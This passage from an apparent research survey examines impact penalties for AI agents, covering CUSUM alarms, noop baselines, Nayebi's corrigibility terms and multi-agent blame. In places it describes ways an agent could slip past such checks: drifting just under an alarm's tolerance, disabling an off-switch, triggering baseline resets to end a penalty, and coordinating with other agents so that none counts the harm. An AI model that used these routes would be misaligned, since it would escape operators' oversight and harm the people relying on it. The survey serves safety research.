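The system was tested against attacks that hide instructions in the text an agent reads. Attacks that put the instructions directly into the user's request succeeded in 45% of cases on average across four language models. Removing the budget raised this to about 86%, a bigger increase than removing any other part of the system caused. Smaller budgets blocked more attacks but also rejected more harmless steps.

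These results show that the check prevents harm, but they are weaker evidence for the value of a running total. Pan and colleagues compared the budget with no limit, not with a separate limit on each step based on the same risk estimate. The attacks also target one harmful action within a short workflow. Because each workflow gets a new budget, an agent that handles a thousand requests a day could do a little damage in each one.

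### Cumulative sum charts

A running total can also serve as an alarm. In *TACIT-Switch* (2026), a system adds up the estimated risk of failure as a language model works, and permanently hands the task to a stronger model when the total crosses a threshold. The *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, is a much older statistical tool for finding small, lasting changes in noisy measurements. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for quality control in factories.

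Let $x_t$ be the difference between the current reading and its normal average, in standard deviations. The chart keeps a total

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+x_t-k)$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. The allowance $k$ absorbs ordinary noise. It is usually half the size of the shift that the operator wants to detect. The total can't fall below zero, so a long run of low readings doesn't build up credit that could hide a later rise. A second total, with the sign of $x_t$ reversed, watches for falls.

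Suppose $k=0.5$, $h=5$, and every reading is 1 standard deviation too high. The total rises by 0.5 each time and passes the threshold at the eleventh reading. An alarm that goes off only when a single reading is more than 3 standard deviations off would never go off.

With random noise, even the single-reading rule raises an alarm eventually. Standard quality-control tables give these average numbers of readings before an alarm, with both methods watching for rises and falls:

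| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Single readings beyond 3 | CUSUM with $k=0.5$, $h=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM detects a shift of 1 standard deviation about four times as fast as the single-reading rule, with fewer false alarms. The single-reading rule is faster only for large shifts, so factories often use both.

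One false alarm in 465 readings would still be too many for an agent that acts every second, because the alarm would sound about every eight minutes. By a standard approximation, raising the threshold to 10 gives about 70,000 readings between false alarms, and the chart still detects a shift of 1 standard deviation after only about 20 readings.

The CUSUM is a monitoring method, not an established impact measure, and it has three weaknesses in this role:

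- The allowance is a tolerance. If an agent changes something by a steady 0.4 standard deviations at every step, and the chart tracks the change per step without noise, the total never leaves zero. After a thousand steps, the change adds up to 400 standard deviations. An agent that learns to avoid alarms could find this gap.
- The chart doesn't identify causes. It reacts to evaporation in the same way as to pumping, unless the operator first subtracts a prediction of what would have happened without the agent.
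- Someone has to choose what to measure. A chart of the water level won't detect a slow loss of fish.

One advantage of an alarm over a penalty is that people can investigate the change before deciding whether it is harmful. With a penalty, designers have to decide in advance how much to penalize the change.

### Nayebi's low-impact term

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) combined a low-impact term with other safety terms and tried to prove how they behave over many steps. A *corrigible* agent lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi's agent maximizes a weighted sum of five terms: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing its task. The weights $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$ decrease in that order, with gaps large enough that the agent should never give up a safety term for task reward.

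The low-impact term resembles attainable utility preservation for an agent that can't see the whole state. At each step, the agent compares what it believes about the world after its action with what it would believe after a noop. The penalty is the average absolute difference over $k$ auxiliary functions:

$$U_4=-\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{noop}}[u_i]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{action}}[u_i]\Big|$$

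In the 2025 version, a noop left the world unchanged, so the term would also have penalized the agent for anything that changed by itself during the step. The version Nayebi published in February 2026 uses the stepwise inaction baseline, in which the rest of the world can still change when the agent does nothing.

Over $T$ rounds, the agent adds up all five terms, multiplying those of round $t$ by $\gamma^t$. The low-impact part of the total is $\alpha_4\sum_t\gamma^tU_4^t$, a discounted sum of stepwise penalties with no budget and no stored total. It therefore has the strengths and weaknesses of other stepwise penalties, and delayed effects count only if the auxiliary functions account for future steps. One of Nayebi's suggested functions measures the chance that the agent could be switched off within a chosen number of steps, which he sets to 1.

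His main theorem is much stricter than this sum. It counts any nonzero impact in any round as a failure and limits the probability of any failure occurring. A long series of tiny changes would therefore count as a failure from the first change.

However, the theorem's conditions are very hard to meet. It requires three safety margins to be larger than

$$\varepsilon_0=\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5)$$

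where $B$ is the largest possible task reward. Nayebi acknowledges that when $\gamma$ is 1/2 or more, raising $\alpha_1$ isn't enough to satisfy the first of these conditions, and suggests limiting the size of the rewards. The condition for the low-impact term is stricter still. Its margin can't exceed $\alpha_4$, and the sum in brackets is more than $4\alpha_4$, because the first three weights are all larger than the fourth. The condition can therefore hold only if $8\gamma/(1-\gamma)<1$, which means that $\gamma$ has to be below 1/9. Such an agent would give a reward two steps away less than 2% of its weight. Limiting the task reward doesn't help, since the first four weights alone already break the condition.

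The guarantee also weakens quickly over time. The upper bound on the probability of failure is proportional to the errors in the agent's learned terms and planning times $\sum_{t<T}\gamma^{-t}$. With $\gamma=0.05$, this sum is about 540 billion after ten rounds.

Nayebi does include a quantity that accumulates, a "control meter" between 0 and 1 that represents how much control people have lost. Each action raises the meter by an amount that depends on the action's risk. In the 2026 version, the meter is used only in the proof and doesn't affect the agent's reward. If no failure occurs, the probability that the meter ever exceeds a level $\ell$ in $T$ rounds is at most $e^{-\ell^2/(2T)}$. For a level of 0.5 and 100 rounds, this bound is 99.9%, so the theorem gives almost no assurance that the meter will stay below 0.5.

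Nayebi also offers two variants of the low-impact term for cases where the smallest possible impact is tiny. One ignores impact up to a tolerance $\tau$ at each step, so it misses gradual change like any other per-step tolerance. The other rounds each step's impact up to the next multiple of a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.1 and there is only one auxiliary function, moving the function's value from 1 to 0 in a single step has a penalty of 1. Doing so in a hundred equal steps has a total penalty of 10, because each change of 0.01 is rounded up to 0.1. Rounding up is better for detecting gradual change, but it also penalizes the agent for every trivial effect of its ordinary work.

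## What counts as doing nothing

Stepwise penalties and their running totals measure how far the agent departs from a noop, the action that counts as doing nothing. In a grid world, the agent can move up, down, left or right, or take the noop, which Turner and colleagues assume exists. Outside a grid world, the designer has to choose a noop, and the choice can make the total penalty many times larger or smaller.

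Suppose the agent in the reservoir example controls the pump by setting its rate. Doing nothing could mean setting the rate to zero or leaving it where it is. The agent sets the rate to 2 units a step and keeps it there for ten steps. Under a stepwise penalty without rollouts, if the noop sets the rate to zero, each step adds 2 to the penalty, for a total of 20. If the noop leaves the rate alone, the first step adds 2 and the other nine add nothing, because the pump would have kept running anyway, so the penalty misses 18 of the 20 units lost. With the initial inaction baseline, the measured loss at the tenth step is 20 under either definition, because the pump was off when the agent began.

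### Pausing and switching off

Krakovna and colleagues define the noop as an action with the same effect as turning the agent off for one time step. To compute that effect, a designer must know how the machine behaves without commands. *Towards a New Impact Measure* treats standby and shutdown as similar because the agent has about the same influence on the outside world in both. That is often true, but a robot arm on standby keeps holding a glass, while one that loses power may drop it.

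The two also differ under attainable utility. In the earlier off-switch example, the agent could still attain 249 after pausing for one step, but nothing after a permanent shutdown. If the designer used permanent shutdown as the default, everything a running agent did would count as a huge gain, and the scaling term would be zero.

For an agent that produces text, Naiff and Goel suggest an empty string as the null action. The designer then has to predict how people react to an empty reply. A confused user might resend the request or report a fault, and the baseline would include that reaction. *Low impact* describes an extreme result of including such reactions, in which an AI that has to cure cancer with minimal impact edits its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done if it had taken the null action.

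### An agent that was never deployed

Armstrong and Levinstein avoid the need for a noop by comparing against a world in which the AI was never switched on. Lindner and colleagues note that this world differs slightly from one in which the agent performs noops forever, because an agent's presence can influence its environment. For example, people walk around a delivery robot even when it stands still.

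The never-deployed world is harder to predict, because it includes people's reactions to the failed start. Armstrong and Levinstein admit that if the start signal failed, the designers would probably try again. The baseline could then contain a running AI a few minutes later, unless the deployed AI leaves such attempts out when it predicts the baseline.

They also worry that if people learn the AI has acted, the news could affect AI development and economic policy, so that even a harmless action has a large impact. In that case no penalty weight is safe, because the AI either does nothing or changes a great deal. They suggest sealing the AI in a box so that nobody outside can see whether it is on.

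If the AI sends messages, the box also needs a stand-in, such as a person or a chatbot, to answer when the AI is off, so that a sensible answer doesn't reveal that the AI is running. But the AI then has the least impact if it imitates the stand-in perfectly, which makes it no more useful than the stand-in. Armstrong and Levinstein try to avoid this by comparing only worlds in which the advice turned out well. The AI can then give excellent advice, as long as the result resembles a world in which the stand-in happened to give equally good advice.

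### Driving

Doing nothing is usually safe for a cleaning robot, but as Lindner and colleagues point out, it probably causes a crash if the agent is driving on a highway. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any point leads to a crash. The agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have ruined the car anyway.

How much the crash hides depends on the forecast. Suppose each step lasts a tenth of a second and a car without a driver crashes after 30 steps. Let $V$ be 1 while the seat is clean and 0 once coffee or a crash has ruined it. If the agent spills the coffee now, the two inaction rollouts differ only for the 30 steps before the crash, so the penalty is $1-\gamma^{30}$.

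| Discount factor | Penalty for the spill | Penalty if the car could not crash |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.26 | 1 |
| 0.996 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 0.03 | 1 |

Raising the discount factor to catch slow effects therefore makes this problem worse. With a discount factor of 0.999, the agent could stain a hundred seats, one after another, and receive a total penalty of 3. Comparing the rollouts at a single time after the crash would give no penalty.

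If the measure also counts gains, it errs in the opposite direction too, counting ordinary driving as impact because each turn of the wheel delays a crash. The counted impact is small when a step lasts a tenth of a second, but if missing one action would wreck the car, every correction is counted as having the full impact of preventing a wreck.

Starting the baseline earlier doesn't always help. In another case from Lindner and colleagues, the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving. If the agent had done nothing from then on, the car would have crashed within seconds, so the initial inaction baseline is a wrecked car for the rest of the trip. A measure that counts only losses doesn't penalize the agent for damaging the car, as long as the car ends up no worse than that wreck. If the measure also counts gains, the agent has a reason to crash the car after collecting its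 reward, which is another case of offsetting.

For an agent in a parked car, doing nothing is a safe baseline at first, but the agent may never set off. *Towards a New Impact Measure* includes a grid world in which the agent has to reach a goal without running over a dog. The agent waits until near the end of its plan to cross the dog's path, because entering the path and stopping there would have an impact. Turner wanted this kind of caution because he thought an impact measure should penalize any plan that would do great harm if someone disabled the agent halfway through.

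By that standard, predicting a crash on the winding road is correct, because switching off the driver in the middle of a bend is dangerous. But a predicted crash is a poor reference point for judging spilled coffee. Designers use the noop both to test whether a shutdown is safe and to separate the agent's effects from everything else, and no single definition of it works well for both purposes in a moving car.

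### Writing or training a default policy

A designer could replace the noop with a policy that experts know to be safe. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road. The baseline car then stays intact, and the spilled coffee incurs its full penalty. But if the policy only follows the road, the baseline includes hitting a pedestrian who steps out. If it also brakes for pedestrians, obeys signals and avoids other cars, the experts have written much of the driving system themselves.

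Lindner and colleagues warn that writing such a policy takes time and isn't always possible. They consider safe baselines for continuous control an open problem that researchers must solve before using impact measures in those tasks.

In the comments on Vika's post, Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy and using it as the stepwise baseline in every state. This policy would capture what normally happens, and the agent would improve on it. This saves the experts from writing rules, but the designer still needs a reward function or examples of behaviour to train the weaker policy, and a model of what that policy would do next.

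The stronger agent also incurs no penalty for side effects that the weaker policy would have caused. If the weaker policy wastes 1 unit of water at every step, the stronger agent can do the same for 100 steps and waste 100 units with a total penalty of zero.

### What people expected the agent to do

Under a stepwise baseline, the impact of other drivers is the difference between what they do and what would happen if they all fell asleep at the wheel. Just staying awake would then have a huge impact on everyone around them. Comparing them with drivers who never left home is no better, since the roads would be empty and every car in a traffic jam would count as an impact.

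Comparing behaviour with what people expected fits ordinary judgement better. Driving normally then has almost no impact, while falling asleep at the wheel has a large one. This comparison works better as an account of what people mean by impact than as a way to compute a penalty, because someone has to find out what people expect. People expect different things, and a person may be surprised by an event but later admit that it was predictable.

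Expectations also adapt to slow change. Suppose a service gets 1% worse every month, and people expect each month what they got the month before and don't notice a 1% difference. The measured impact is zero every month, but after five years the service is 45% worse.

### Comparing with the present

The current state is the easiest baseline to compute because it doesn't require predicting what would have happened otherwise. Turner said he liked this option a lot and kept coming back to it, despite his objection about shutdown. The off-switch example, in which the running agent can attain 250, illustrates that objection numerically.

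| Behaviour | Attainable utility afterwards | Change from the current state | Change from a forecast of noops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the shutdown | 0 | 250 | 0 |
| Disables the off-switch | 250 | 0 | 250 |

The two baselines therefore give opposite incentives. The reader who suggested the current state as the baseline replied that letting itself be shut down seemed like the agent's lowest-impact option. That is true if the designer measures something the shutdown doesn't affect, such as a water level. Turner's objection applies when the designer measures what the agent can attain.

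The agent is also running in a related baseline, the starting state, but the evidence on this baseline is mixed. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, the agent that used it disabled the off-switch unless the penalty's weight was above 1. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, agents that used it left the switch alone. The results may differ because Turner and colleagues compared the starting state with a forecast several steps ahead, while Krakovna and colleagues compared it with the state the agent was actually in.

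The predicted result of doing nothing depends on what the agent expects people to do. In another example from *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the agent at first thinks a shutdown is unlikely, so the default outcome is that it stays on. Once it sees a person preparing to use the off switch, the default outcome becomes shutdown, and disabling the switch incurs the full penalty.

### When people come to rely on the agent

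The consequences of the noop can change during deployment even if its definition stays the same. The following example illustrates this with invented numbers.

An agent runs the pumps that deliver 100 units of water a day to a town. At first, an experienced crew is on standby and would deliver all 100 units if the agent stopped. But as the agent keeps working, people leave the crew or get out of practice, so the amount the crew could deliver at short notice falls by 0.2 units each day.

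Now suppose that the agent starts delivering only 90 units. The table shows the stepwise penalty for that day, without rollouts.

| Day | Delivered if the agent does nothing | Penalty for delivering 90, losses only | Penalty for delivering 90, gains and losses | Penalty for delivering 100, gains and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 200 | 60 | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| 500 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 100 |

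If only losses count, the penalty for the shortfall disappears by day 50, because from then on the crew would deliver no more than the agent does. If gains count too, then from day 26 onwards the agent is penalised less for delivering 90 than for delivering 100. The agent's behaviour and the definition of the noop stay the same throughout, while the baseline changes by too little each day for anyone to notice.

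Rollouts could detect the growing dependence itself, but only if the model predicts that the crew loses practice every day the agent works. If the lost practice never comes back, each day of service lowers what the town would get without the agent by 0.2 units. These losses add up to 100 by day 500, but the daily penalty is tiny compared with the benefit of delivering a day's water.

The initial inaction baseline does better here because, without the agent, the crew would have stayed in practice and delivered 100 units every day. The shortfall of 10 therefore counts on day 500 as it did on day 0. But this baseline can be dangerous when the agent provides something new. If the agent brings water to a dry district and people move there, the baseline still has no water supply, so the agent could reduce its penalty by cutting off the water. Naiff and Goel note more generally that reversing an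 old change can cause severe harm, because people may have made decisions that depend on it.

If the baseline is the current state, Turner's objection gets stronger as the town comes to rely on the agent. If the measure includes the town's water supply, accepting a shutdown counts as a small change on day 0 and a very large one on day 500. The town could limit the problem by having the crew run the pumps regularly, which would keep both the baseline and the off-switch usable.

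### What happens by default and what ought to happen

Vika replied to the concern about bad defaults that a baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen. Specifying what should happen usually requires people to supply information about each environment, which impact measures try to avoid. She also compared doing nothing to never having been deployed.

This is a good answer when the bad outcome has nothing to do with the agent. It is weaker for the driving cases and the town, where the default is bad because the agent has taken over a job. If the agent had never been deployed, a person would still be driving the car and the crew would still be in practice. If the deployed agent takes a noop, the car has no driver and the town has no water. Vika's comparison therefore supports the never-deployed baseline, but it doesn't justify replacing that baseline with a noop once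 people have handed the agent a job.

For the moving car, even the initial inaction baseline doesn't match her comparison, because that baseline begins after the person has let go of the wheel. A matching baseline would have to begin before the handover and predict how the person would have driven the rest of the trip.

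## When to fix the baseline and when to move it

Starting the baseline before the handover is manageable for a car trip. For an agent that runs a town's pumps for ten years, the model would have to predict what would have happened over those ten years if the agent had never touched them. An operator can avoid such long forecasts by restarting the baseline from time to time, but each new baseline includes everything the agent has already changed.

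Suppose an agent lowers a reservoir by 0.4 units at every step, nothing else affects the level, and an alarm sounds when the level is more than 5 units from the baseline. If the operator resets the baseline to the current level every 10 steps, the difference never exceeds 4 units, so the alarm never sounds, even though the reservoir has lost 40 units after 100 steps. If the baseline stays fixed at the starting level, the alarm sounds at step 13.

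The loss goes unnoticed because of the tolerance. The ten readings of 4 add up to the full 40, so the operator could record each final reading, with its sign, and set a second limit on their sum. Water that the agent puts back would lower this sum but not the running total in the 2018 budget.

### Choosing the starting date

The table shows how much of the loss remains visible for different starting dates. The agent takes 0.4 units per step from a much larger reservoir for 1,000 steps, and each reading comes just before the next renewal.

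| Baseline starts at | Reading at step 1,000 | Earlier loss left out |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 400 | 0 |
| Start of a 250-step epoch | 100 | 300 |
| Start of a 100-step episode | 40 | 360 |
| Last task reward, with one every 10 steps | 4 | 396 |
| Previous step | 0.4 | 399.6 |

In a simulator, the start of the episode is the natural baseline because the software resets the world to $s_0$ each time. A deployed agent's world is never reset, so if its software treats every user request as a new episode, the baseline restarts while the effects of earlier requests remain. Updates cause the same problem when each new version starts with a fresh baseline. A company that releases a version every three months then resets the baseline just as often, without deciding to.

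Fixing the baseline at the deployment date avoids this, but the comparison becomes less informative as time passes. Without the agent, the town might have bought another system or built a second reservoir, and the model's prediction of which is a guess.

Vika's hybrid restarts the baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward. The new baseline is whatever would follow from the state at that moment if the agent took only noops. After the agent is rewarded for taking the vase off the belt, the new baseline has the vase off the belt, so the agent has no reason to put it back. In the door example, the agent isn't rewarded until it reaches the store. Until then, the baseline has the house door closed, so the agent has a reason to close it.

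The hybrid requires sparse task rewards, without the small extra rewards that designers often add to guide learning. The agent must also compare inaction rollouts at every restart and at the end of the episode, so that the comparison includes effects that have not yet occurred.

These conditions suit an agent with occasional, distinct jobs. An agent that earns a reward for every unit of water it delivers would restart its baseline at every delivery, which is almost the same as using the stepwise baseline. The agent also has some control over when it earns rewards. If it loses 20 points at every step for a lasting deviation, it can finish a trivial job to restart the baseline and end the penalty.

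Naiff and Goel discuss a compromise in which the agent chooses a policy for a fixed-length window, and the baseline stays fixed within it. The agent then has a reason to close a door it opened a minute ago, but not to reverse what it did years ago. The agent may still undo useful work within the window, and the comparison misses effects that appear after the window ends.

They also describe a penalty from 2022, by Griffin, Skalse, Hammond and Abate, that keeps a fixed baseline but charges only for changes in the deviation. If $d_t$ is the deviation at step $t$, the charge for the next step is $\gamma d_{t+1}-d_t$. Over an episode of $T$ steps that starts with no deviation, the discounted charges add up to

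$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t(\gamma d_{t+1}-d_t)=\gamma^T d_T$$

Without discounting, an agent that drains 10 units from the reservoir receives a total penalty of 10, whether it drains them early or late, and a total of 0 if it then refills the reservoir. This removes the advantage that late damage has under an ordinary fixed baseline. With discounting, however, the final deviation adds very little to the penalty after a long episode, as in the future-task method.

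Many designers still restart the comparison at every step. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses this stepwise baseline because it doesn't penalize one action's effects repeatedly and gives inaction a penalty of zero. Both are advantages, but neither helps detect change that accumulates over many steps.

Whoever sets the baseline date should do so before seeing any readings, since otherwise they could choose a date that hides the damage. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes charging agents for lasting outside effects, much as an insurer would. Similarly, under this proposal, a contract fixes the default action (the noop) so that the operator can't pick a convenient one after seeing the charge.

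### How errors grow as the baseline ages

An old baseline is less reliable than a recent one only if the forecast error grows faster than the agent's effect. The table compares the agent's effect of 0.4 units a step with three sources of error: random disturbances with a standard deviation of 1 at each step, a model that misjudges evaporation by 0.1 units a step, and an initial error of one billionth of a unit that doubles at every step.

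| Steps since the baseline began | Agent's effect | Random disturbances | Misjudged evaporation | Doubling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 3.2 | 1 | 0.000001 |
| 30 | 12 | 5.5 | 3 | 1.1 |
| 40 | 16 | 6.3 | 4 | 1,100 |
| 100 | 40 | 10 | 10 | Larger than the reservoir |

Independent disturbances partly cancel, so their combined size grows only with the square root of time. An older baseline therefore makes the agent's steady effect easier to see. A constant bias grows as fast as the effect, so waiting neither helps nor hurts. With the doubling error, the forecast is excellent for 20 steps and useless after 40. (In a real reservoir the error would stop growing once it covered the whole range of possible levels.)

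Weather is the standard example of this doubling, which is characteristic of *chaotic* systems. An agent that walks across a yard stirs the air slightly. Weeks later, the weather everywhere differs from what it would have been, and so do harvests, traffic and chance meetings. The predicted world without the agent then differs from the actual one in almost every detail, whatever the agent did.

As Lindner and colleagues warned, an agent that predicts all these effects may do nothing. Lowering the penalty's weight lets it act, but under either inaction baseline the penalty then no longer separates serious damage from the changes in weather that ordinary actions cause. Lindner and colleagues think chaos matters less if only unusual actions set it off, such as firing a weapon, because an agent can do most jobs without them. Chaos set off by moving around is harder to avoid, since almost every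 task requires movement.

A penalty on the difference between two histories could also give a powerful agent a reason to control the weather and force it back onto the path it would otherwise have taken.

Using the same chance events in both forecasts, as Krakovna and colleagues suggested, doesn't solve this. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (Chen, Wang and Li, 2026) explains why the method works when it works. Suppose the outcome of each action is $C+E$, where $C$ is background variation that the action doesn't affect and $E$ depends on the action. If both forecasts share the same $C$, subtracting one from the other removes it. If each draws its own $C$, the variance of the difference grows by twice the variance of $C$.

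Chen and colleagues tested this on four simulated machines, mixing 64 randomly wandering signals into what the model observed. One network learned the differences between actions directly, and another learned to predict whole futures. They scored each network's error in predicting an action's effect, on a scale where predicting no effect scores 1. For a cart balancing a pole, the first network scored 0.000007 and the second 1.22. For a walking machine, both did worse than predicting no effect. The experiment didn't involve an impact penalty, and the actions didn't affect the 64 signals. If the agent disturbs the weather, the weather is no longer a shared $C$ and doesn't cancel.

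### Coarse variables and probabilities

Armstrong and Levinstein proposed ignoring most detail. Their AI describes the world by millions or billions of broad variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds with the same values count as the same. If $X$ means that the AI is switched on and $V_w$ is the list of values in world $w$, the penalty is

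$$R=\max_w\big|P(V_w\mid X)-P(V_w\mid\neg X)\big|$$

The AI only estimates the probabilities of these variables, so nobody has to measure them all. The idea is that an AI could hardly take over the world without disturbing some of them.

This formula is poor at detecting gradual shifts. Suppose the only variable is a reservoir's level, rounded to whole units, and chance gives it a standard deviation of 10. The most likely level has a probability of about 0.04, so $R$ can't exceed about 0.04 if the spread stays the same, even if the AI lowers the average by 40 units. Adding variables lowers this limit because each combination of values is less likely. The formula mainly detects an AI that makes one particular future unusually certain. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions could work. One candidate is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities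 that the two distributions give to any set of levels. It is about 0.95 when the reservoir's average level falls by 40 units.

Lindner and colleagues doubt coarse variables for two reasons. First, the world remains just as chaotic, and small disturbances can also change coarse features, such as whether it rains on a given day. Second, an advanced AI may do better by changing its own description of the world, and the designers then no longer control how coarse that description is.

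A coarse variable can also be unimportant. Naiff and Goel retell Armstrong's example of an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth and noticeably alter the planets' orbits after a billion years. Killing every human would be trivial in comparison if impact were measured by displaced mass.

The more promising part of the proposal is comparing probabilities instead of single histories. Suppose chaotic weather leaves a reservoir at an average of 80 units on day 100, with a standard deviation of 10. One agent only walks around. Two others also drain a little water each day.

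| What the agent does | Average gap between one run with the agent and one without | Gap between the averages of many runs |
|---|---|---|
| Only walks around | 11.3 | 0 |
| Also drains 5 units in total | 12.0 | 5 |
| Also drains 20 units in total | 21.0 | 20 |

In single runs, the harmless agent appears to change the level by 11.3 units, and draining 5 units barely raises that figure. Averaging over runs cancels out the weather's effect, so the drained water becomes visible. It also removes the agent's incentive to steer the weather back to its old path.

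The drawback is the amount of computation required, which is greatest for slow, small effects. In this example, estimating the gap with a standard error of 1 unit takes 200 runs with the agent and 200 without. An effect of half a unit would require a standard error of 0.1, which takes 20,000 runs of each kind.

Averages can hide a change in the spread. An agent that makes the reservoir overflow half the time and run low the other half may leave the average water level unchanged. Comparing whole distributions would reveal the change. Comparing only each person's risk can also hide harm across a population. If a pollutant raises the yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of a million people, each person's risk barely changes, but the expected number of deaths rises by 10 a year.

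Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures is better suited to such thinly spread effects. It asks how much information about the world, perhaps 50 years later, an ideal reasoner would need before it could tell whether the AI had ever run. If the AI shifts many independent readings by a tenth of a standard deviation each, no single reading reveals much, but about 460 of them typically provide ten-to-one evidence. (As printed, the number rises as the AI gets harder to detect, so a designer would have to reverse it to use it as a penalty.)

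Nayebi's low-impact term compares expected values in roughly this way. So does the insurance-style scheme, which compares the probabilities of different outcomes at the next step for designated things such as financial ledgers and databases. But both look only one step ahead unless the designer adds a longer forecast, so neither is evidence that the method works over the long periods where chaos is a problem.

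### Many agents that each contribute a little

Suppose 100 agents each take 0.6 units of water from a reservoir, and the town has a shortage if they take more than 50 units in total. Together they take 60. If any one agent had taken nothing, the total would have been 59.4 and the shortage would still have happened, so each agent can truthfully report that it made no difference to whether there was a shortage.

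Measuring the water level causes no difficulty, because each agent accounts for 0.6 units and the shares add up to 60. A problem arises when the harm isn't proportional to what each agent does.

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) defines contribution for groups as well as individuals. A group's contribution is the improvement that would have followed if its members had acted as well as possible while everyone else behaved as before. If only the shortage counts as harm, each agent alone contributes nothing, but any 17 together contribute the whole harm, because the other 83 would have taken only 49.8 units. A company that runs a thousand copies of one agent therefore has good reason to use a single baseline in which none of the copies run.

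Dividing the harm among separate agents requires another rule, such as the *Shapley value*, which averages what each agent adds over every order in which the agents could join. In the reservoir example, the 84th agent to join always causes the shortage, and each agent is equally likely to be the 84th, so each is responsible for 1% of the harm. When agents differ, there are soon too many combinations to calculate the value exactly.

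*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) studies robots that are harmless alone but cause trouble together, such as warehouse robots that block a corridor with large shelves. The joint penalty grows with the logarithm of the number of robots, since an eleventh robot hardly makes a blocked corridor worse. In the simplest version of the formula, eleven robots incur a joint penalty of 2.48, whereas penalizing each robot only for the difference it makes would give 0.96 in total.

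Their method instead estimates how much each robot could have reduced the penalty, then scales these estimates so that they add up to the whole penalty. In a test with two real robots, this reduced the share of harmful states from 40% to 10%. Penalizing each robot for its own difference only reduced the share to 39%.

Under the paper's formula, a robot that could have prevented nothing still receives about half as large a share of the blame as one that could have prevented everything. The method also needs a monitor that can already identify harmful combinations. The method penalizes what the robots are doing at one moment, so gradual damage would count only if the state included a running record of it.

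Agents can also hide each other's impact by acting as backups. If two agents run the same pumps and each would take over if the other stopped, a noop by either one changes nothing, so both have a measured impact of zero. Armstrong and Levinstein noted that many low-impact AIs could together have a large impact, and suggested making each one indifferent to whether the others exist. That solves the backup problem, because each agent counts the whole effect as its own. It doesn't help in the town, where an agent that ignores the other 99 predicts no shortage.

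In the same paper, they use this indifference to produce a large impact on purpose. Two AIs aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. One supplies the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical, and each cares only about worlds in which the other is switched off. Each therefore expects the laser to miss and counts its own output as low-impact, but together they deflect the asteroid. The same arrangement could let many agents cause a large harm that none of them counts.

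### Environmental baselines

Environmental scientists and regulators have long dealt with both problems. In *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995), the biologist Daniel Pauly argued that fisheries scientists tend to judge losses against the stocks they saw at the start of their careers. The next generation starts with smaller stocks and treats those as normal. If three successive generations each see a stock shrink by a third, it has fallen by about 70% overall.

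Pauly's remedy was to treat old anecdotes as data. He mentioned a colleague's grandfather who, in the 1920s, was annoyed by the bluefin tuna caught in his mackerel nets between Denmark and Sweden. For *Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California*, Sáenz-Arroyo, Roberts and colleagues (2005) questioned 108 fishers from three generations. The oldest named five times as many depleted species as the youngest, and few of the young fishers realized that large fish had ever been common. For an AI agent, a stored record of the world at deployment can serve the same purpose as the old fishers' memories, and operators should keep it even if they renew the working baseline.

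US environmental review shows one way to combine two comparisons. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, federal agencies study a project's effects before approving it and compare it with taking no action. Regulations from 1978 also required them to consider the project's *cumulative impact*, its effect "when added to other past, present, and reasonably foreseeable future actions", whoever took those actions. The definition included "individually minor but collectively significant actions".

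The choice of baseline mattered in *Grand Canyon Trust v. FAA* (2002), a federal appeals case about a new airport near Zion National Park in Utah. The aviation agency had compared the new airport's noise with that of the airport it would replace and found little change. The court sent the decision back because the agency hadn't considered the total noise in the park, including noise from all other flights.

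An impact measure could work similarly, using a recent baseline to determine what the agent did and the accumulated total to determine how much it matters. For example, if $V$ is 100 times the natural logarithm of the water level, taking one unit from a reservoir of 100 adds about 1 to a stepwise penalty, and taking one from a reservoir of 20 adds about 5. The agent is penalized only for the water it takes, but the penalty for each unit depends on how much is left, no matter who took the rest.

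The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that wrote the regulations, repealed the legal definition of cumulative effects in 2020 and restored it in 2022. In February 2025 the Council issued a rule removing all of its regulations under the Act, and it made the rule final in January 2026. The Act still requires agencies to study the reasonably foreseeable effects of a project, but it doesn't define cumulative effects, and each agency now follows its own procedures. The Supreme Court also narrowed these reviews in May 2025, when it held in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that the agency reviewing a railway in Utah didn't have to study the effects of separate oil drilling and refining projects that the line might encourage.

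## Tests on learning agents, from SafeLife to language-model agents

In the early grid worlds, an agent had only a few chances per episode to do damage. An experiment on accumulated change needs longer episodes, more things to damage, and a score that covers the whole episode. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a set of environments with all three.

SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, a living cell with two or three living neighbours survives, and every other living cell dies. Some patterns never change, some oscillate, and others grow chaotically.

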